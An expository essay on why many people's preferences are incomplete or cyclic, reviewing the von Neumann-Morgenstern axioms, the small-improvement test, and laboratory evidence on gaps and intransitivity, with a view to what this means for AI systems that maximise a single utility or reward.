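# Incomplete and cyclic human preferences, and the choices needed to complete them

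## What a set of preferences must satisfy to become an objective

Decision theory describes what a person wants with a preference relation, which records which options she weakly prefers to which others, meaning she finds them at least as good. People who build artificial agents usually want a utility function instead, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options so that a machine can search for the option with the highest number. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions a preference relation must meet before a utility function can represent it, including when the options are risky. Many people's preferences appear not to meet these conditions. Before a machine can maximise a utility function on behalf of such people, someone has to add to their preferences or overrule some of them.

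The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), discusses a woman who must choose between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher. She knows a good deal about both, but she neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good. Suppose she has an AI assistant instructed to maximise the satisfaction of her preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), describes that instruction as part of the dominant approach in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. The assistant could pick a career for her, call the matter a tie, or hand the question back. In her view, neither career is at least as good as the other, so there is no maximum for the assistant to find, and her preferences don't determine which of these it should do.

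### The four axioms

Weak preference is enough to define all the other comparisons. A person strictly prefers A to B if she weakly prefers A to B but not B to A, as when she would rather have tea than coffee. She is indifferent if she weakly prefers each to the other, as when an apple and a banana would please her equally. If she weakly prefers neither to the other, the pair is a gap, as with the two careers.

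The first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, or axioms, is completeness, which requires that for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. An investor who can rank any two portfolios satisfies it for portfolios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the axiom as fairly compelling for options this similar, but much less so for options that differ in kind. For instance, it is doubtful that everyone should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

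Transitivity is the condition that whoever weakly prefers A to B and B to C also weakly prefers A to C. For example, someone who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than cocoa must like tea better than cocoa. Some philosophers think transitivity can fail harmlessly. A buyer might compare one pair of cars by speed, another pair by safety and the remaining pair by looks, and the three resulting preferences need not be transitive. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes how a car seems to the buyer, the change belongs in the description of the option, and that preferences over fully described options stay transitive.

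The remaining axioms concern lotteries, options that give different prizes with known probabilities. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one a person prefers. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a flip with the same odds that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Many people violate this axiom in well-known problems without seeming irrational.

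Continuity is the condition that if a person ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is as good to her as B. For example, if she prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate, she is indifferent between a banana and the toss of a suitably weighted coin for an apple or chocolate. People often object that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars. The Stanford entry answers that the same people would accept the small risk of death in crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

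### The theorem, and what each axiom does in it

For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive, because only then can the options be put in a single order, with ties allowed. Any numbers that preserve this order will do, so their averages can't determine which of two gambles is better. Suppose one 50-50 gamble has prizes numbered 2 and 4, and another has prizes numbered 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the prizes in the same order but lifts the second gamble's average to 5, which puts it ahead.

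Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem removes this freedom. A preference relation over lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the person weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when L's expected utility is at least M's. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility.

The construction uses each axiom in turn. Completeness and transitivity guarantee a best outcome and a worst one, with the rest ranked between them. The best gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. Continuity guarantees that, for every outcome in between, the person is indifferent between that outcome and some lottery over the best and the worst. The chance of the best in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. Independence means that replacing an outcome inside a larger lottery with its matching lottery doesn't change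 the ranking. Repeating these replacements reduces every lottery to one between the best and worst outcomes, where the chance of the best equals the original lottery's expected utility. The person prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), continuity makes a single number per option sufficient. Without it, a person might prefer any reduction in her risk of death to any sum of money. Each option would then need two numbers, one for the risk of death and one for money, with money compared only when the risks are equal. The paper likens independence to a cancellation law in algebra, because removing whatever two lotteries share doesn't change which one is preferred.

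The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints was arbitrary. In the Stanford entry's example, a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 3/4. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. The second scale multiplies the first by four and adds one, and any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only in this way, by the choice of zero and unit. The ratio of differences stays the same, so on both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. We can't infer from the numbers that Cardiff is good in any absolute sense, or that one traveller's step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is as large as another's.

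### Telling a gap from a tie

An assistant that cannot elicit a preference from the woman might reasonably conclude that she is indifferent. The small-improvement test checks whether she is. Let A be the legal career, B the philosophical career, and A+ the legal career with an extra $1,000.

1. She prefers neither A nor B.
2. She prefers A+ to A, since the money makes the same career a little better.
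3. Suppose she were indifferent between A and B. By transitivity, whatever beats A must also beat B, so she would have to prefer A+ to B.
4. Ask her. If she still does not prefer A+ to B, she was not indifferent, and the pair is a gap.

A small change to one option is enough to break a tie, but it may not resolve a gap. Chang points out that a large enough raise would make law the better career and a large enough pay cut would make it the worse one. If the careers were tied, they would balance at exactly one salary. With a gap, she has no preference across a range of salaries.

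Leonard Savage used a version of the test in 1954, before it had its current name, to separate preference from indifference. Ronald de Sousa (1974) and Joseph Raz (1986) then used it to argue that some options are incomparable. The third step relies on transitivity, so a person who fails to prefer A+ might have intransitive indifference instead of a gap. This is a real possibility when the improvement is too slight to notice. Chang's later paper *Hard Choices* therefore recommends enlarging the improvement until the person clearly notices it. For example, if a dollop of cream on the apple pie is too small an improvement to notice, the tester can add a second dollop and some cinnamon, then check whether the person now prefers the pie to the lemon sorbet.

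Critics of the test, including Donald Regan, suspect that the woman simply doesn't know how the careers compare. One may well be better for her, or the two may be exactly equal, and she can rationally report only that she does not know which. Chang answers with cases in which there is nothing further to know. Someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea is the authority on which tastes better to her. She can judge that neither does, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. A sceptic can accept this for drinks but deny it for careers, where nobody has that authority. Chang's replies there are weaker. They rest on how common such judgements are, even after careful comparison, and on how odd it would be for people to get them systematically wrong. The dispute matters for an assistant because it can look for the missing fact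 if the woman lacks a preference out of ignorance, whereas there is no missing fact to find in the case of the tea and the coffee.

Chang thinks such options stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity, rather than being incomparable. Broome thinks it may be vague which is better. On either view, the woman has no settled preference or indifference between the options, and a utility function cannot represent that.

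### Preferences in the mind and preferences read off choices

The test asks for a judgement, so it assumes that a preference is something in the person's mind. Most philosophers hold that a preference is a judgement that one option is more desirable, and that it explains what the person chooses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in similar terms. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) quotes them basing utility on an "immediate sensation" of preference, and asking the reader to accept only "for the moment" that a person's preferences are complete.

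Many economists instead define preference by choice, an approach called revealed preference. A person prefers whatever she takes when she could have had something else. If she always has to choose something, her preferences are complete by definition. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who picks three apples and four oranges over another bundle she could afford. The economist records a preference whichever bundle she picks, so no observation could count as a gap in her preferences.

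Forced choices hide gaps for the same reason. A record that the woman chose law is the same whether she preferred it, was indifferent and tossed a coin, or could not rank the careers and had to take something. Several forced choices together can make incomplete preferences look cyclic. Suppose she must choose each time and picks A over B, then A+ over A, then B over A+, but only the choice of A+ over A expresses a preference. An observer who reads all three choices as preferences finds a cycle and may wrongly conclude that she is irrational.

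Letting people decline to choose would avoid this. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) allow four answers to a comparison: the first option, the second, indifferent, or incomparable. They note that common practice is to discard the cases a person leaves undecided. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the data that developers use to align AI systems generally come from forced choices, without the answer "incomparable".

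### Adding a preference and overruling one

Gaps and cycles both prevent preferences from being represented by a utility function, but repairing them changes the person's preferences in different ways. The woman holds one preference among the three careers, A+ over A. A complete ranking that keeps it can place philosophy above A+, level with A+, between A+ and A, level with A, or below A. Each of these five completions adds to her preferences without contradicting the one she held. The additions are not independent, because placing philosophy above A+ also places it above A by transitivity.

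If a person's preferences form a cycle, however, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, no complete and transitive ranking contains all three, so someone has to overrule at least one of them. The ranking A, B, C keeps the first two and reverses the third. It can't treat A and C as tied instead, because a transitive ranking that puts A above B and B above C must put A above C. Violations of independence also require overruling a preference, as long as the descriptions of the outcomes stay fixed.

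Many decision theorists hold, following Richard Jeffrey, that a rational person's preferences may have gaps as long as the gaps can be filled without breaking the other requirements, above all transitivity. On this view, rationality constrains the judgements she holds but does not require her to hold more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such preferences coherently extendible. However, we can know that a gap can be filled coherently without knowing which way of filling it is hers.

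### Why a single number presupposes a complete ranking

The ordering of the real numbers is complete and transitive. For any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and if x is at least y and y is at least z, then x is at least z. A designer who gives every option a single number and ranks the options by score therefore produces a ranking without gaps or cycles, even if the underlying preferences had them.

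Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, builds this in. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of this reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues proved which conditions preferences over courses of events must meet for the hypothesis to hold when the reward depends only on the agent's latest experience. The preferences must satisfy the four axioms and a fifth. The fifth requires that adding the same experience to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a discount factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that experience. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis can encode only goals that contain no incomparable options.

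A system with several objectives still has the problem if a formula merges them at the end. Wang describes the planning software of a self-driving car, which adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use and picks the path with the best total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible view of how to distribute risk. The alternative is to keep the objectives apart as a list of numbers and record a preference only when one option is better on all of them. Drago and colleagues explain that such a list can represent a ranking with gaps, but that there is then usually no single best option for the machine to find.

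The assistant advising on careers faces the same limit. If its utility function assigns law a higher or lower number than philosophy, it contains a preference the woman does not have. Equal numbers also misrepresent her, because law with an extra $1,000 must then score higher than philosophy. The assistant will recommend law because of the $1,000, even though the extra money did not make her prefer law when she was asked.

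## Evidence that people cannot rank some options

Forced choices hide gaps in people's preferences, so an economist who wants to detect these gaps must either infer them from odd patterns in the choices or give people a way to avoid choosing.

People's preferences change with how they are asked. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment with two programmes for controlling pollution on a beach. Subjects either chose between the programmes directly or did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally good. The psychologists expected direct choice to favour the programme that did better on pollution, the more prominent criterion. Such studies have found systematic differences between the two procedures. Cailloux and Destercke take this as a sign that people lack a clear preference for every pair of options. But a badly worded question can also distort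 the answers of people who have a complete ranking. Most of the recent experiments therefore let people avoid the choice and study when they avoid it.

### Letting people say they don't know

The simplest solution is to let subjects answer "I don't know", but a bored subject could give that answer to avoid thinking. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tried to give people a reason to use it honestly. They had 639 people recruited online compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was, while another paid $14 and $2 respectively. For each pair, a subject could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say she did not know how she ranked them.

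To determine the subject's payment, an algorithm used her answers to estimate her taste for risk, ignoring every "don't know". It then predicted which of two gambles she would choose in a question she never faced, and she received that gamble as payment. Answering when she had a preference improved the prediction, but guessing when she had none could make it worse, so she had a reason to say "don't know" only when she had no preference.

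About 39% of the subjects said at least once that they didn't know, but subjects gave this answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who gave it did so for 3.3 of the 50 questions on average, and the most undecided subject did so for 17.

Subjects seem to have understood the difference between being unable to rank two options and ranking them equally. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two equally and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. The pairs that people called equal had similar payoffs, while the payoffs of the pairs they couldn't rank differed more. Subjects also took longer to answer "don't know" (10.5 seconds on average) than to state a clear preference (8.8 seconds), which counts against the idea that they chose "don't know" to save effort, although the difference was only marginally significant.

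Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that the payment rule doesn't guarantee that answering honestly is in a subject's interest, and that a subject who would like to randomise between two gambles has no way to convey this to the algorithm. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they cannot prove honesty optimal for every subject and rely on checks like those above. The algorithm can also rank every pair of gambles, including those a subject said she couldn't rank. To avoid imposing a complete ranking, Nielsen and Rigotti paid some subjects by a different rule, which used only comparisons that followed from the subjects' stated preferences. The rate of "don't know" answers was about the same under both rules.

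In a further test, 200 new people compared options with hidden payoffs, some of them inside long sums, and 76% said at least once that they didn't know. Not all of these answers show gaps in their preferences. Someone who can't compare an option that pays $14 or an unknown amount x with one that pays $14 or an unknown amount y lacks information, and someone faced with "5 − 3x + y" may just not want to do the algebra.

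Every subject also had to choose between the same gambles without the option of saying they couldn't rank them. In 14% of the cases where subjects had stated a clear preference, they now picked the other gamble. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals reveal gaps people are unaware of. If so, 98% of the subjects had at least one gap, declared or hidden. This figure also needs careful interpretation, because each subject had roughly 45 chances to reverse a preference. If everyone had a complete ranking and slipped at random in 5% of comparisons, about 90% would still reverse at least once.

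The reversals were concentrated in the pairs that other subjects said they couldn't rank, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two sets of comparisons. This is better evidence for hidden gaps, but mistakes could also explain it, because people make more of them when two gambles are close in value. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that their data can't distinguish hidden gaps from random variation in choice.

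Forcing people to choose made them less consistent. Forced choices violated transitivity 4.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for strict preferences that people stated freely, or 3.3% once ties are included. Of the forced violations, 29% involved a pair that the subject had elsewhere called tied or unrankable, but so did 22% of the forced choices that respected transitivity. Missing preferences therefore explain only part of the inconsistency.

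### Uncertain odds and uncertain tastes

A person may be unable to rank two gambles because she is unsure of the odds or unsure how much risk she wants to take. Economists have a model for each case, and the two gambles above illustrate both models.

Let p be the chance that the word is a verb. The $9-or-$11 gamble pays 9 + 2p dollars on average, and the $14-or-$2 gamble pays 14 − 12p. These are equal when p is 5/14, or about 36%. Suppose a woman cares only about the average payoff, but can say only that p is between 30% and 50%. At 30%, the $14-or-$2 gamble has the higher average, $10.40 against $9.60. At 50%, the $9-or-$11 gamble has the higher average, $10 against $8. In Truman Bewley's model, she prefers a gamble only if it does better at every probability she considers possible, so she prefers neither gamble here and has a gap in her preferences.

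Now suppose she knows that p is one third. The $14-or-$2 gamble then averages $10 and the $9-or-$11 gamble averages $9.67, so she should take the first if she is indifferent to risk and the second if she is fairly averse to it. If she hasn't settled how averse she is, she has several utility functions instead of one. Robert Aumann proposed in 1962 that such a person prefers one gamble to another only when all her utility functions rank it higher, which again leaves some gambles unranked.

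Nielsen and Rigotti asked each subject how likely a verb was and whether she was certain of her answer. Of the 47% who were uncertain, 43% had reported a gap in their preferences, but so had 36% of those who were certain. They then repeated the experiment with about 300 new people who were told the odds, and 37% reported a gap. They conclude that most of the gaps come from tastes rather than beliefs, though this rests partly on people's own reports of how certain they are. Karni and Vierø have proposed payment schemes that reward truthful answers and would measure gaps in beliefs and gaps in tastes separately.

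The reason a person can't choose affects what will help her decide. Nielsen and Rigotti give the example of a person who can't choose between two insurance policies. Health statistics may settle the matter if she doesn't know how likely she is to fall ill, but they won't if she doesn't know how much risk she is willing to bear.

### Letting a coin decide

Other experiments let people hand the decision to a random device. In the first experiment in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015), subjects could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. They knew the mix in urn A, which changed five balls at a time from 100 red to 100 black over 21 decisions. Urn B held 100 balls in a mix that nobody in the room knew. In each decision, subjects could choose either urn or a middle option, worded as indifference, that left the choice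 to a fair random device.

Someone who chose red and has a single estimate of the number of red balls in urn B, say 50, should be indifferent in only one of the 21 decisions. If she can only narrow the number to between 40 and 60, she can't rank the urns when urn A holds 45, 50 or 55 red balls, so she may take the middle option several times. About half of the subjects took the middle option more than once.

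In a control experiment, Cettolin and Riedl replaced the urn with unknown contents with a sure payment. Hardly anyone then took the middle option more than once. If subjects had been careless, or had wanted to avoid responsibility for a bad outcome, they should have kept taking the middle option, which was still available. A dislike of responsibility could still explain the results if people feel it only when the odds are unknown.

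Caution is a more serious alternative explanation for why people choose a coin toss. Suppose you can bet that the left of two shapes is larger or that the right one is, and you have no idea which. A fair coin toss between the bets gives you exactly a 50% chance of winning, whichever shape is larger. If you dislike unknown odds, you may prefer the coin toss to either bet. This is called hedging, and because it reflects a preference for known odds, it doesn't show that your preferences are incomplete.

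The published version of the urn study, Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), added an experiment to find out why people kept choosing the random device. About half of those who did so behaved as though they had incomplete preferences, about a third as though they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both descriptions. The share of all subjects who clearly fitted incomplete preferences was therefore nearer a quarter than the half reported in the working paper.

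Halevy and colleagues ran a stricter test in 2025, using bets on which of two shapes was larger. They asked 218 subjects what known chance of winning would be worth as much as a bet on each shape, and allowed a range as an answer. They also asked subjects to choose one bet or mix the two in any proportion. A subject with one definite estimate should give two single figures that add up to 100%, and should mix only if both are 50%. A cautious subject has more freedom, but Halevy and colleagues proved that even very general models of complete preferences, including those that allow for hedging, rule out some combinations of answers. For instance, nobody with such preferences would give a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes and then mix the bets equally.

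In the study, 73% of the subjects gave a forbidden combination at least once and 42% did so in three or more rounds. Among those who passed all three basic checks of understanding, the figures were 62% and 30%. Subjects mixed the bets in 63% of all rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of these cases and hedging another 38%, which leaves 30% that no model of complete preferences in the study could explain. A comparison of two rounds suggests that difficulty alone isn't the cause. Subjects were about equally good at picking the larger of two squares and the larger of two rectangles, yet they gave forbidden combinations in 28% of the rounds with the rectangles and 19% of those with the squares, perhaps because comparing rectangles means weighing height against width.

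These gaps concern only beliefs, since every subject wanted to bet on the larger shape and could have found out which it was by measuring. The evidence from randomising gives less support for gaps in tastes. In another experiment, designed to separate the leading explanations of why people mix options, random variation in choice accounted for most of the mixing and incomplete preferences for only a small part.

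### Paying to put off a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, could not decide between them and left with neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) repeats this story to motivate two experiments at the University of St Andrews, in which some subjects could pay to delay a decision.

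The subjects saw menus of two to five headsets with similar prices and different strengths, such as a basic model from a famous brand and a wireless one from an obscure brand. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each subject had to make a final choice from one menu drawn by the computer, and one in four won the headset she chose. A winner who had deferred lost £1 of her £7 allowance in the first experiment and 50p of £8 in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 and £6 respectively. Because deferring cost something but less than changing a choice, subjects had no reason to defer when they had a clear favourite, and some reason to defer rather than guess when they didn't.

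According to Nielsen and Rigotti, who cite an earlier version of the paper, 35% of the subjects deferred. Those who could defer generally made more consistent choices than those who had to choose every time. An incomplete ranking described most of the people who deferred better than a complete one did. They also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness than people who never deferred, which suggests that deferring reflected a stable trait.

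Costa-Gomes and colleagues concede that deferral alone can't identify a gap. In the first experiment, subjects knew they could try out the headsets before the final choice, so a person might have paid £1 for information. The second experiment removed this opportunity, but subjects could still have deferred to get more time to think. Halevy and colleagues add that a person may defer because her tastes change or because she likes to keep her options open. The forced group showed some sign of learning, as they became more consistent during the session without receiving any new information. Amartya Sen calls a gap "tentative" if it comes from limited information and "assertive" if it comes from an unresolved conflict of values. Only a tentative gap can be expected to close when a subject learns more, but deferral doesn't show which kind she has.

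### Separating indecision from indifference

Someone who defers might just be indifferent and unwilling to toss a coin. Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, addressed this by letting people choose several options at once. His 282 subjects saw 50 menus made from six pairs of £10 gift cards. Half the subjects could also defer, at a cost of 30p. Everyone received a pair of cards from one randomly drawn menu. A subject kept her full cash allowance if her final choice was one of the options she had selected earlier, so selecting several options she liked equally cost her nothing. If she had selected the whole menu, she got one of its options at random, which made it risky to include anything she liked less.

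Gerasimou compared each subject's choices with three models. In the first, she has a complete ranking and selects whatever is best. In the second, her preferences may have gaps. She selects the options that are at least as good as everything else on the menu, and defers if there are none, so selecting two options indicates a tie and deferring indicates a gap. In the third, she selects every option that nothing else on the menu beats, so selecting both A and B could mean either a tie or a gap. Her choices from other menus can distinguish the two, as in the small-improvement test, because an option that beats A but not B rules out a tie. In *Small amendment arguments* (2025), van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens derive the exact conditions of rationality under which such tests reveal a gap.

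Gerasimou dropped nine people who always deferred or always selected everything. A complete ranking best described 35% of the remaining subjects, and a model with gaps best described 21%. None of the three models described the other 44% well. Ties and gaps could be told apart in the preferences of nearly two thirds of the subjects best described by a model with gaps.

Laziness is again a poor explanation for deferring. The option to defer always came last on the screen, and subjects often had to scroll down to reach it. They also took longer to defer when there were more options, about 6 seconds with two and 13 seconds with four, so they apparently read the options first.

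An earlier experiment, whose design Gerasimou contrasts with his own, gave less support for gaps. Subjects chose among four paid tasks and earned a small bonus for each additional task they selected, which gave them a reason to select every task they liked equally. Complete and transitive preferences could explain 40% of the observed choices, and allowing for gaps or for differences too small to notice did not raise that figure. A model with gaps includes complete rankings as a special case, so it can never fit fewer choices and would normally be expected to fit a few more by chance. Four tasks give only six pairs in which a gap could appear, but the result is still a reason not to treat every departure from a complete ranking as a gap.

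Testing for an incomplete ranking is also harder than testing for a complete one. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that, without completeness, checking whether a set of choices fits the model is computationally hard when the researcher can't control which menus people face.

### How common gaps are

Published estimates of how many people cannot rank some options run from about 10% to 98%. Much of the spread comes from differences in method. Nielsen and Rigotti report that only about 10% of people showed indecision in two studies from the 1980s, where answering "I do not know" let the experimenter choose for the subject. In a 2015 study by Cubitt and colleagues, 87% of subjects said at least once that they were unsure whether they preferred a lottery or a sum of money. But as Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out, those subjects got the same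 reward however wide a range of uncertainty they reported. Most of these figures also count everyone who appears unable to rank a pair even once, so they rise with the number of questions.

Three studies give some idea of how often people fail to rank a pair. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects said they didn't know in about 3% of comparisons between simple money gambles. Gerasimou's subjects deferred on 12% of menus with two bundles of gift cards, though some may have had other reasons for deferring. In about 19% of the rounds with shapes, subjects mixed the bets in a way that Halevy and colleagues could not reconcile with complete preferences. Because the tests differed, these rates alone can't show that gaps are more common for some goods than for others. Nielsen and Rigotti infer from their low rate that forced choices are a fairly good guide to people's tastes when the gambles are simple.

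All of this behaviour can still be explained without gaps in people's preferences. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) assumes that everyone has an underlying utility function, and that people who call themselves indecisive are responding to considerations besides the value of the options. *Choices without preferences* (2025) takes the opposite view and analyses several well-known anomalies as rational choices by people who have no preference between the options. A utility function combined with enough other considerations could fit almost any answer, so the case for gaps depends on experiments that specify in advance what complete preferences would rule out. The shape experiment does this best, but it is about beliefs, not tastes. For tastes, the strongest evidence is that people keep saying they can't rank gambles whose odds they know.

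The experiments therefore suggest that a substantial minority of people, and perhaps a majority, cannot rank some options even when the stakes are a few dollars, but that such cases are rare when the options are simple. None of the experiments tested choices like the one between two careers. We can reasonably expect more gaps there, since people had most trouble with gambles that were far apart, but nobody has measured this. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) offers one way to study larger decisions. It gives each option a lower and an upper utility, so that some options may not be comparable, and shows how aggregate data can refute the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. It applies the method to the 2018 mid-term elections in Ohio.

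Such data may show intransitive preferences as well as incomplete ones. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports failures of both completeness and transitivity in a single experiment on choice under uncertainty. Economists usually give up only one of these conditions, and according to the paper, nobody has yet tested a model of choice under uncertainty that gives up both.

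## Evidence that preferences run in cycles

People can report a gap in their preferences, but they rarely report a cycle, so researchers have to infer cycles from separate choices. People often choose differently when they face the same pair again, and a few such slips can look like a cycle. Anyone who wants to remove cycles needs to know which are real, because correcting a slip restores the person's own ranking, while breaking a real cycle overrules one of her preferences.

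### Tversky's lotteries

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment designed to produce cycles. He used five lotteries, each with some chance of paying a prize and otherwise paying nothing.

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
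| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky suspected that people compare such lotteries one feature at a time and ignore small differences in probability. Suppose a woman picks the lottery with the larger prize when the chances of winning differ by 2/24 or less, and the one with the better chance when they differ by more.

1. Between a and b, the chances differ by 1/24. She ignores this and takes a for its larger prize.
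2. Between b and d, the chances differ by 2/24. She ignores this too and takes b.
3. Between a and d, the chances differ by 3/24. She now goes by the chance of winning and takes d.

She prefers a to b, b to d and d to a, which is a cycle, although she applied her rule correctly each time.

In a pretest, Tversky had 18 students choose three times between each pair of neighbouring lotteries and three times between a and e. He kept the eight who usually chose the larger prize between neighbours but the better chance of winning between a and e. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose 20 times between the lotteries in each of the ten possible pairs, with other choices mixed in. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

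*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reprints the results for three of the students. The first chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but chose e over a in 85%. Tversky concluded that five of the eight students violated transitivity. He had selected students who seemed likely to violate it, so this result does not show how common cycles are.

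### Why majority choices can mislead

Because the students' choices varied, Tversky counted a student as preferring one lottery to another if she chose it more than half the time. Let p(x, y) be the probability that a person chooses x when offered x and y. Tversky's test, called weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least 1/2, then p(x, z) is too.

A person can fail this test without ever having cyclic preferences. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic who meets her student at an alumni centre (A), a library (B) or a coffee shop (C). Each time, the student offers two of the three places, and the academic picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day.

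| Day | Closest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

Suppose a person ranks A above B on two days out of three, B above C on two, and C above A on two. If she faces each pair equally often on each day, she will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle even though her ranking on any given day is transitive.

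The triangle inequality, a test that allows for such changes of ranking, requires p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) to be at most 1. If someone ranks x above y 90% of the time and y above z 90% of the time, both rankings must hold together at least 80% of the time. Transitivity then puts x above z, so she should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. If she does so only 70% of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1 and she fails the test, even though her majority choices are transitive. The academic passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. With up to five options, a person's choice probabilities satisfy every triangle inequality exactly when some mixture of strict rankings could have produced them.

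However, using the triangle inequality as a test means treating all variation in a person's choices as changes of ranking and none as mistakes. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) show the problem in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* with an example adapted from the psychologist Michael Birnbaum. A man always ranks x above y above z, but he mistakenly picks the lower-ranked option in 5% of choices between x and y, 5% between y and z, and 25% between x and z. His sum is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which is above 1, so he fails the triangle inequality even though his ranking is transitive and never changes.

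Tversky's students also had to choose every time. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that forced choices can make ties and gaps in preferences look like cycles. For example, if a person tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three options, two of the eight possible results are cycles.

### The dispute over Tversky's data

In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found a mistake in Tversky's statistics. He had compared his test statistic with a standard distribution that doesn't apply when a hypothesis consists of inequalities, as weak stochastic transitivity does. With the right distribution, only one of the eight students significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues counted over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction. Ranyard and colleagues have since repeated the test with more accurate methods and found significant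 violations by three students.

Regenwetter and colleagues preferred to test for the triangle inequality, which at most two of Tversky's students violated significantly. They also reanalysed 107 datasets that pooled many people's choices. Twelve violated the inequality, but only four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce if nobody had cyclic preferences. They concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. But pooling can also hide cycles. If a tenth of the people in a sample have cyclic preferences and the rest have ordinary rankings, the pooled choices may satisfy the inequality easily.

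Whether the first student's choices count as evidence of a cycle depends on the method. She fails weak stochastic transitivity. Her choices among a, c and e also exceed the triangle inequality's limit of 1, since 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, but a standard significance test can't rule out chance as the cause of the excess. A Bayesian comparison of how well each hypothesis predicted her choices favours an unrestricted model by about ten to one over a model that requires the triangle inequality.

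Birnbaum's true-and-error model allows for both changes of preference and slips. It assumes that each person has a pattern of preferences, transitive or cyclic, which stays fixed within a session but may change between sessions. It also assumes that each pair of options has its own error rate. If someone answers the same question differently within a session, the model counts one answer as a slip. Birnbaum applied the model to a 2018 experiment by Butler and Pogrebna and, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report, found that 7 of the 22 participants had cyclic preferences at least part of the time. The cycles did not fit Butler and Pogrebna's explanation that people favour whichever lottery is more likely to beat the other.

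### A function that can represent a cycle

No utility function can represent a cycle, but a function of two options, v(x, y), can. It measures how strongly a person prefers x to y, and she weakly prefers x to y exactly when v(x, y) is at least 0. The function is skew-symmetric, meaning that v(x, y) = −v(y, x). Economists have used such functions for cyclic preferences since a 1974 paper by Shafer.

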